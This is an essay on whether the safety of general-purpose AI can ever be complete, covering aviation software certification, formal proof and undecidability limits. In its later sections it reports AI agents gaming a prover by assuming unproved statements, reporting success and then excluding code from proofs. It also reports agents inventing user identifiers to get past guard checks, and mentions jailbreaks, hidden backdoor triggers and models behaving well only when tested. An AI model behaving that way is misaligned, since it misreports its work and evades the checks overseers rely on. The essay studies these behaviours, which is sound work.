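# Can the safety of general-purpose AI models ever be called complete?

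## What it means to finish making a system safe

In most branches of engineering, the safety work on a product comes to an end. Engineers write down what the product must do and under what conditions, check it against that list, and release it. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks their developers never listed in advance, are harder to finish in this way. People who work on these models disagree about whether their safety work could ever be complete, and about what "complete" would mean.

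Ordinary engineered parts have stated requirements they can be tested against. David Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, gives the example of a metal rod rated to bear a certain weight, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures. A tester applies the load, and the rod either stays within its limits or fails. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worked at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, recalls in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that his colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, had to output a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated noise and drift, as long as its surroundings stayed within stated bounds.

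One user asks a language model to draft a will, another has it run code on a company's servers, and a third gives it a budget and tells it to operate a business. Byrnes says nobody knows what the data sheet would look like for an AI told to found and grow a company. Developers do write long documents on how their models should behave, and one reader replied to Byrnes that these get longer as the models get more capable. People disagree about whether such a document could ever cover everything that matters.

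### Requirements, specifications and the world

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough that somebody can check the system against it. Verification is that check, while validation compares the specification with what people need. For example, a rod specified to hold 500 kilograms might pass verification but fail validation because the crane it goes into lifts 800.

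Both checks hold only within an operating domain, meaning the stated conditions of use. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door that opens to a password. The lock keeps strangers out of an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves, but the same lock and software may be useless in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them.

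Some risk remains even inside the operating domain, after engineers have taken every safety measure they planned. Nobody expects this residual risk to be zero. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation at about one per billion flight hours.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The usual British definition adds that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), leaves out those adjectives because a bad safety case is still a safety case. It also points out that every case relies on assumptions it doesn't argue for. For example, an argument that engineers have eliminated all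 the hazards they identified may assume that they identified all the credible ones.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to the world around it in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave says of their framework that it settles what successful completion of requirements engineering means. It uses three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. Domain knowledge, K, is what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The specification, S, describes the machine's behavior at its boundary with the world, using only what the machine can sense or control. The requirements work has succeeded when

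K, S ⊢ R

The sign in the middle means "entail", so anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, instead of K, and insists that the deduction must require no further knowledge of the environment. K must therefore include every fact about the world that the requirement depends on, and those facts must be true.

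Easterbrook uses an example from Jackson to show what happens when one of those facts is false. Reverse thrust slows an airplane after landing and is very dangerous in the air. The software cannot directly sense that the plane is moving on the runway, but it can read sensors that pulse when the wheels turn.

| | Statement | Light touchdown on a wet runway |
|---|---|---|
| S | Reverse thrust is on offer if and only if the wheel sensors pulse | True |
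| K, part 1 | The wheel sensors pulse if and only if the wheels turn | True |
| K, part 2 | The wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway | False |
| R | Reverse thrust is on offer if and only if the plane is moving on the runway | False |

R follows logically from the first three statements. On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook counts the failure to detect the landing as a major factor among several, and the aircraft's real logic was more complicated than three lines. But in the simplified version, the software meets S, so no test of the code against S could have revealed the problem. The error was in K.

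The missing fact may also concern something that looks irrelevant. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, assuming the driver wants to start driving. On a hot day, the air conditioning speeds up the motor, and the controller releases the handbrake whether or not the driver wants to start driving.

Easterbrook defines verification as checking whether the program satisfies S, and whether S and K together imply R. A computer could in principle do both if S, K and R were stated precisely enough. Validation means checking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and facts about the world. He calls this inherently subjective, since two people can disagree about what is true and what anyone wants. Jackson adds that a general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. So even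 for a handbrake, validation ends when someone judges that it has gone far enough.

### A finite list: software for aircraft

Aviation has one of the best-developed ways of judging when the work of making a system safe is finished. In December 2011, the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published DO-178C, which is guidance for airborne software. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft first assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its misbehavior could have. The levels range from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software that has no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet, with none for Level E. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level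 C and 26 for Level D.

The objectives are concrete. For instance, the software's high-level requirements must comply with those of the wider system, and the finished code must comply with the high-level requirements. At the more critical levels, the tests must together execute every statement in the program. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, states that an applicant who takes this route should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the data to show it. Applicants may propose another route if it ensures equivalent safety. The work still takes judgment. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) notes that DO-178C itself contains a warning against treating its tables as checklists, because compliance involves more than the tables cover.

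Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and found that its premises concern correctness. Sign-off asserts that the software correctly implements the requirements its developers received, with a degree of confidence that suits the software's level. This is a claim about safety only if a separate process has already put everything that safety needs into those requirements. A team that follows the guidance faithfully can still end up correctly implementing bad requirements.

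None of the objectives in DO-178C directly requires a demonstration that the software requirements are complete, and the guidance does not explain why the objectives for a given level are sufficient. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but agreed on little about why. Holloway's earlier paper, *Making the Implicit Explicit*, sorts the 71 Level A objectives by the part they play in the argument. He judged that 21 probably bear on whether the software is correct, 36, or about half, on how much confidence that conclusion deserves, and 14 on the context. The FAA also approves software only as part of a specific product, so the approval does not extend to other products that use the same software.

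Even so, the method has a strong record. Soon after DO-178C appeared, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error in the roughly two decades the previous edition had been in use.

### Five senses of "complete"

Someone who says the safety work on a system is complete could mean any of five things, each of which rests on a different assumption.

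| Sense | The claim | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Every property proved | A mathematical proof shows that the system has each safety property | Exact statements of the properties, and an accurate model of the system and its surroundings |
| Every requirement met | Each item on the list has its evidence | A closed requirement set: a finite list that covers everything that matters for safety |
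| Enough tests passed | The test record supports a stated failure rate | An agreed rate, and tests that resemble real use |
| No serious objection left | Reviewers have answered every serious defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt some part of the safety case | A written case for a stated use, and agreement on which doubts are serious |
| No further work needed | Nobody has to monitor, repair or reassess the system again | A system and a world that both stay as they are |

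A certified airliner is complete in one of these senses but not in another. Its software has met every objective on the certification list, but aviation authorities plan for safety work to continue after that. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents for as long as the type flies, and when investigators find a fault, the FAA issues an Airworthiness Directive that orders a correction or a workaround. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes that led to that grounding among system failures, which often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each meet their own requirements.

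General-purpose models make safety work harder to finish in all five senses, most obviously because their tasks aren't listed in advance. In Zave and Jackson's formula, each new task brings its own requirements (R) and its own domain knowledge (K). For the will, K includes the inheritance law where the client lives; for the code, the setup of the company's servers; and for the business, the habits of customers nobody has met yet. Manheim wrote in 2023 that language models had nothing like a specification of what they must and must not do, or of where people can and cannot use them. Safety audits could check a model for many known kinds of failure, but there was no agreed standard for it to pass.

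Programmers wrote the reverse-thrust software, and its logic can be stated in a line, but a language model's behavior comes from training on a very large number of examples. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the result too opaque for the kind of understanding that high assurance depends on. This causes problems for proofs, which need an accurate description of the system, and for any method that traces each piece of a program back to a requirement. Still, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can satisfy the list of objectives for Level D, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional software development.

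Some users deliberately try to make a model fail, whereas a wet runway defeats a wheel sensor only by accident. A person who wants forbidden help will search for a phrasing that the testers missed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a failure rate estimated from tests is valid only if the testers drew their cases at random from the situations the system will meet in use. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so such an estimate doesn't apply to them. Byrnes observes in a reply under his essay that, despite years of work, nobody has yet made a language model that users could not jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules).

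New tools change the setting in which a model works. Suppose a developer has a sound safety case for a model that answers questions in a chat window, then connects it to an email account and a payment system. A mistake that a reader could once have ignored can now send money, and objections that reviewers had answered for the chat window apply again. This is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations where people tested a system and those where they use it. Byrnes compares it to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and perhaps 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain.

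Whether safety work on a model can ever stop depends partly on what later retraining changes. Under EASA's guidance, anyone who modifies approved aviation software should analyze what the change affects, then carry out whatever verification the analysis calls for. That works well when engineers can tell which functions a change affects. But retraining can change parameters throughout a model, and developers cannot reliably tell from them which behaviors have changed, so it is hard to know how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

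## The view that safety can be completed by proof

Some researchers would rather use mathematical proof than tests to show that powerful AI is safe. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including ones attackers haven't thought of yet. On this view, safety work on a system is complete once a computer has checked a proof that the system meets its safety requirements.

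*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems able to cause disasters should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone can't show that they do. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also plant a hidden trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. The paper compares AI safety with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

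### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Under the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is domain knowledge (K), and the safety specification is closer to a requirement (R) than to a specification (S), because it can concern effects in the world as well as behavior at the machine's boundary.

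For a self-driving car, the world model would describe a set of driving scenarios, with their roads, weather and other drivers. The specification would be a set of ranked rules, and the verifier would prove that the car obeys them in every scenario, or put an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Even after the proof is finished, the design relies on monitors that check, while the car drives, whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and on a backup system for when they don't.

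Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
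| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges; 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests; 2: standard tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 8: a known limit on how much remains unchecked; 9: a sound upper limit on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

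Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes today's tests and automated attacks. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. When people are too hard to predict, the world model can list everything they might do, and the proof must then hold for each possibility. For example, if the driver ahead might brake, swerve or carry on, the proof must show that the car is safe in all three cases.

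The AI can stay a black box if the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people need to understand only that program. This partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby's worry that learned systems are too opaque for high assurance.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's coauthors, had argued in 2023 that engineers should design systems that can be proved safe. Engineers can choose to build only programs that come with proofs, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what arbitrary programs will do. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested replacing neural networks, or at least the critical modules, with ordinary software that AI writes or extracts from a trained network. The chips and sensors that the software relies on would have their own proofs. Early products might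 include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working outside a given region.

### What a finished proof covers

The best evidence that this can work comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, the seL4 team completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the team found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. This strongly supports the view's central claim that a proof can eliminate the kind of error it addresses.

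The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct. A later proof removed the need to assume this of the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. The team also assumes that devices such as disk controllers, which can write to memory without going through the processor, don't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still work out a secret by measuring how long operations take.

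Further proof can remove some of these assumptions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, down to the bytes the processor runs.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and boot code | Assumption | Proof |
| Management of memory-translation hardware | Assumption | Proof |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Assumption | Proof, for the devices in the model |
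| Several processor cores at once | Outside the proof | Proof |
| Leaks of secrets between programs | Proof in some configurations, but not for timing | Outside the proof |
| Real hardware behaves like its formal model | Assumption | Assumption |

No proof about the kernel can establish the last row, which concerns the physical chip. Formal descriptions of chips can also be wrong. The MIT researchers found a bug in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor, along with 11 bugs in xv6.

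In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this gap. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but a program running on a machine is part of a chain of physical causes, which people know about only through experience, and experience never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that using proof as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

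The logician Jon Barwise agreed with Fetzer that there is a gap between a proof and a physical computer, but he didn't share Fetzer's pessimism. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, pointed out that all applied mathematics involves proving theorems about a model and relying on the model to fit the world, and that models of computers fit unusually well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team doesn't think so, and runs hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to find out whether the specification describes what the developers intended. It also accepts that a cosmic ray could change the contents of memory. Fetzer's argument therefore refutes a claim to absolute certainty, but Dalrymple and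 colleagues claim only a guarantee relative to a world model.

Barwise was more worried about the people and surroundings a computer system has to deal with. Many bugs are failures to anticipate a situation or a use, and a good model of the user might have to include her beliefs and desires. He wrote that modeling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. A general-purpose AI model has a great many users, in situations its developers didn't choose.

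### A payment limit and a ban on serious harm

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills but wants it never to spend more than $1,000 a day. Engineers give the bank password to a small gateway program, and the agent can only send payment requests to the gateway. Let T be the total paid so far today, which starts at zero each midnight. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the gateway follows one rule:

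pay only if a > 0 and T + a ≤ 1,000, then replace T with T + a

The proof is short. T starts at 0, which is within the limit. If T is within the limit before a request, it is also within it afterwards, because the gateway either refuses and leaves T unchanged, or pays after checking that the new total is within the limit. So T never exceeds 1,000, however many requests the agent makes. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so retraining the agent cannot invalidate it.

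Writing out the proof also exposes the assumption that the gateway finishes one request before it starts the next. If two requests for $600 arrived together and the gateway checked both before updating T, it would pay out $1,200. Engineers can fix that inside the program and prove that the fix works. Other assumptions concern the world outside the program. The bank has to pay each amount exactly once, and the agent must have no other way to spend money. If somebody emails a company card number to an inbox the agent can read, the company may lose more than $1,000 even though the theorem about the gateway remains true.

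One might formalize the requirement that a model never helps anyone do serious harm by saying that, for every output, no person causes serious harm that they would not have caused without that output. "Serious harm" is vague, and people disagree about hard cases. "Would not have caused" requires a comparison with a world in which the model had refused to answer. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of both harm and causation, but verification would still require knowing what each reader will do. An explanation of which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed will lead most readers to keep them apart, but might lead one to mix them on purpose. The text is identical in both cases, so checking it alone cannot show how a reader will use it.

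Listing everything a person might do worked for the driver ahead, but it doesn't help much with the people who read a model's answers. Almost any useful answer has some possible reader who would misuse it, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reader would reject nearly everything. A developer could instead estimate how many readers are dangerous, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

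Dalrymple and colleagues discuss ways around the problem. A developer could require the model never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A developer could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but the proxy might match people's judgments in ordinary cases and stop matching them once a capable system optimizes for it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't special to proof. That seems right, but a proof meant to complete the safety work needs a statement that leaves out nothing important, while a rough one is enough for a method that only reduces harm.

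### Models of biology and society

Skeptics with a background in practical software argue that the world model is out of reach for the AI dangers people worry about most. Biology and society have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could deduce what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, a computer might have to simulate both the virus and a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell, but a human body has tens of trillions of much more complicated cells.

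The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point. In 2024, scientists mapped one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Accurate data about society is even harder to get. For example, a developer who wants to prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone doesn't know whether the user will post it online, put it in a speech or delete it.

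Defenders of the approach reply that they only need to prove things about systems they have designed for the purpose, not about every possible system. For example, engineers could have a DNA synthesizer compare each order with a list of known pathogens and prove, without simulating a body, that its software never makes a listed sequence. This is a good answer for the machine itself, but the synthesizer would still make a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. Biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list, and they couldn't use the proof about the software to determine when the list is complete.

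Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps relative to the model, the chance that it stays safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed minimum is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The actual figure may be much higher, but a developer who wants a strong guarantee over a long period needs an extremely accurate model or has to keep checking it.

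They also reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be good at predicting the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is somewhat persuasive for scenarios in which an AI escapes human control, but less so for misuse, where the danger comes from what millions of users might do with the answers. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI that people are trying to check. The paper itself expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and understandable, and says such a model would be a form of artificial general intelligence.

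### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most developers, even for ordinary software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand, and uses Claude Code, a general coding tool with no special training in theorem proving, to prove whole lemmas. The xv6 verification took 102 days, including the time to build a new framework for it. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or some 240 lines for each line of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the work in detail, with prompts about three times as long as their paper, but they didn't have to read the proofs because a proof checker verified them.

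In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software, for which the prover established 49,280 statements. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work. After allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, though this rests on a single comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI might automate much of the expert labor that verification requires, and for software it now does. These results greatly strengthen the verifier part of their case.

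They help less with the specification. In Philipp's collection, an agent wrote code for SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers, and put two inputs to an encryption key in the wrong order. The code passed every proof because the proofs only ruled out errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with another SSH program worked, and the mistake was discovered only when the first encrypted packet failed. Agents also cheated. When one could not prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After a rule banned that, agents began excluding code from the proof instead. So even if a computer can check every step of a proof, a person still has to read what it proves.

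The xv6 theorem specifies which text may appear on the screen after a user types certain commands, but it doesn't require any text to appear, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does produce output.

AI might write the specifications as well. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in AI agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A verifier that starts from a wrong translation can approve a dangerous plan. They rate the certainty of these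 figures as very low, and GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may do far better. But researchers could count the errors only because the benchmark included correct translations, and nobody has a correct formal translation of "serious harm".

Simple rules about an agent's actions are easier to write down, and the evidence on enforcing them is more encouraging. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions while a model is choosing its next one. In tests on retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and GPT-5 completed slightly more of its tasks. Another study in the survey tested two smaller models with a guard that blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers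 to get past the checks. That finding also has very low certainty, but it suggests that an agent might look for another way to spend money while the payment gateway still enforced its limit. The company's engineers would have to think of every other way and guard it too.

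## The view that complete verification is impossible in principle

Some researchers argue that nobody will ever finish proving general AI safe, however good the tools for writing proofs become. Even if engineers wrote down exactly what counts as safe, they say, no computer could reliably tell which AI systems meet the definition. The argument rests on a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936 and another H. G. Rice published in 1953.

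### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program, D, could. A programmer could then write another program, G, that runs D on G's own code, then runs forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will run forever. D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

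Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. A program computes a function, returning an output for some inputs and possibly running forever on others. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute one that doesn't. "Returns an answer for every input" and "never returns a forbidden word" are both non-trivial. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

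The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets it out in a few steps. Suppose a checker could decide some property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead.) Pick a program q whose function has P. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program N that does two things when it receives an input y:

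1. Run M on w, ignoring y.
2. If M stops, run q on y and return the result.

If M stops on w, N gives the same results as q, so it has P. If M runs forever, N never reaches step 2 and returns nothing, so it lacks P. The checker's result for N would therefore show whether M stops on w. No program can determine this for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the everyday example of a program with the instructions "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". If opening the safe is forbidden, the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One such program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that was an open problem in November 2026. A tester who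 runs the program for a million steps will see nothing wrong.

If a program opens the safe, anyone can confirm the violation by running it up to that step. But no method can confirm the safety of every program that keeps the safe closed. No general method can confirm either compliance with or violation of the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer.

### Applying the theorem to AI

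*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) models an AI agent as a program that repeatedly receives an input and chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. Rules sort the possible histories into Good and Bad, and an agent whose history is Good always has at least one Good action available. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to show that no automated procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will always choose a Good action. The proof also requires that some program can follow the rules, a condition that any sensible rules meet. Jilk concludes that people should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI.

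Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach the same result using a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even with a perfect judge, no verifier can decide, for every AI, whether the judge would accept all of that AI's outputs, because someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it.

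Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, writing that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable", particularly if models become general enough. They recommend letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. They also ran ten ethical debates among chatbots to see how easily the agents changed one another's opinions, but the debates don't test the mathematical claim.

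### Every program and one program

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that has to work for every program. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not rule out deciding a particular case. Jilk accepts this too, and gives the example of an agent that never acts, which obviously does nothing Bad. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers, but mathematicians prove new ones all the time. People have also proved useful things about the seL4 kernel and the payment gateway.

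The fact that no checker works for every AI therefore doesn't imply that nobody can verify a given AI. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 does apply to individual statements. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, some true statements have no proof, including some statements that a particular program is safe. But, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued, developers can choose to build only programs that come with proofs. They can replace the Goldbach program with one that never touches the safe.

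Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make much the same point in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of their argument. They recommend building AI only from parts that engineers have proved aligned, and combining the parts only in ways that preserve alignment. A finite set of parts could then yield infinitely many systems, all with proofs. This avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, but it doesn't help much with today's language models, which are trained rather than assembled from proved parts. For a trained model, the theorem leaves open whether a proof exists and how hard it would be to find.

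### The cost of checking a finite model

A language model with fixed weights, a limited context and a limited output can receive only finitely many inputs, so a computer could in principle try each one and have the judge check the result. If the model picks its words at random, the computer can check every output it might produce. For such a model, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Melo and colleagues count 2^L possible inputs of L bits. A message of 125 characters is about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10^301 different messages. They suggest 2^80 as a tractable scale, which would cover every message of ten characters.

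Methods that avoid trying every input separately also run into limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory a checker needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these results describe the worst case and that restricted systems may be easier to check. The results are a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast method for all networks, but a developer has only one network to check at a time, and it may not be among the hardest to check.

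Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't make complete verification possible, and brings together four results about systems that don't change.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | One procedure that decides a safety property for every program | A proof about one program |
| Gödel's theorem | One formal system that proves every truth of arithmetic | Choosing a program whose safety the system can prove |
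| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | A procedure that lists every logical sentence true in all finite structures | Checking a sentence in one finite structure, or proving particular sentences for all of them |
| PSPACE-hardness | A fast procedure for every specification, even in one finite structure (if P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe) | Fast checks of easier specifications |

Gumbau Mezquita combines them into a trilemma. No verifier can be sound (approving only safe systems), complete (approving every safe system) and tractable (running fast enough to be useful) all at once. As the right-hand column suggests, this is again a limit on verifiers that have to handle every case. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that the guarantee must also hold for whatever the AI becomes next.

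### Tools, memory and retraining

A model that stops after every reply may never stop once a developer runs it in a loop as an agent. If it can also write unlimited notes to itself, it may be able to run any program, and Rice's theorem then applies to agents of that kind. No real computer has unlimited memory, but even one megabit has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check one by one. A proof doesn't have to check each state separately, however. For example, the proof about the payment gateway covers any number of requests.

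Melo and colleagues would require every AI to halt. The simplest way is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R is the reward for reaching state s, and C is a penalty that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much better, because it is outside the agent and works whatever the agent's goals are. The penalty works only if the agent pursues this utility, which is the sort of thing the verifier was supposed to find out.

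They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the length of the inputs is also limited, but not otherwise. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program M for n steps, and misbehave if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a procedure that could decide the safety of all such programs would solve the halting problem.

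Another of their proposals, a filter, avoids this difficulty. It runs the judge on each output before anyone sees it, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless answer. The filter works even if there is no limit on the inputs, because it checks only the outputs the model produces.

Jilk also points out that engineers would have to redo a proof about an agent every time they revised it, for example by retraining it. Jilk suggests a "governor", a separate program that, like the payment gateway, lets through only permitted actions and needs no new proof when the agent learns. The governor would still need new rules if the agent gained new sensors or tools. Agents that build their own successors are harder to handle, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary successor will always be Good. The designers could require every successor to keep the same governor, but Jilk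 isn't sure that a computer could always decide whether an action counts as installing that governor.

### A claimed conflict between safety and generality

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns AI that rewrites itself, with an update rule that turns the current program into the next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will leave its safety status unchanged. One condition is that the update turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, and calls such a system narrow. On this view, AI cannot be both general and certifiably safe over time.

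The theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it, as the paper's example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input. The update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. No program is safe after that update, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. No algorithm can decide whether the current version is safe, but its safety is a premise of the inference.

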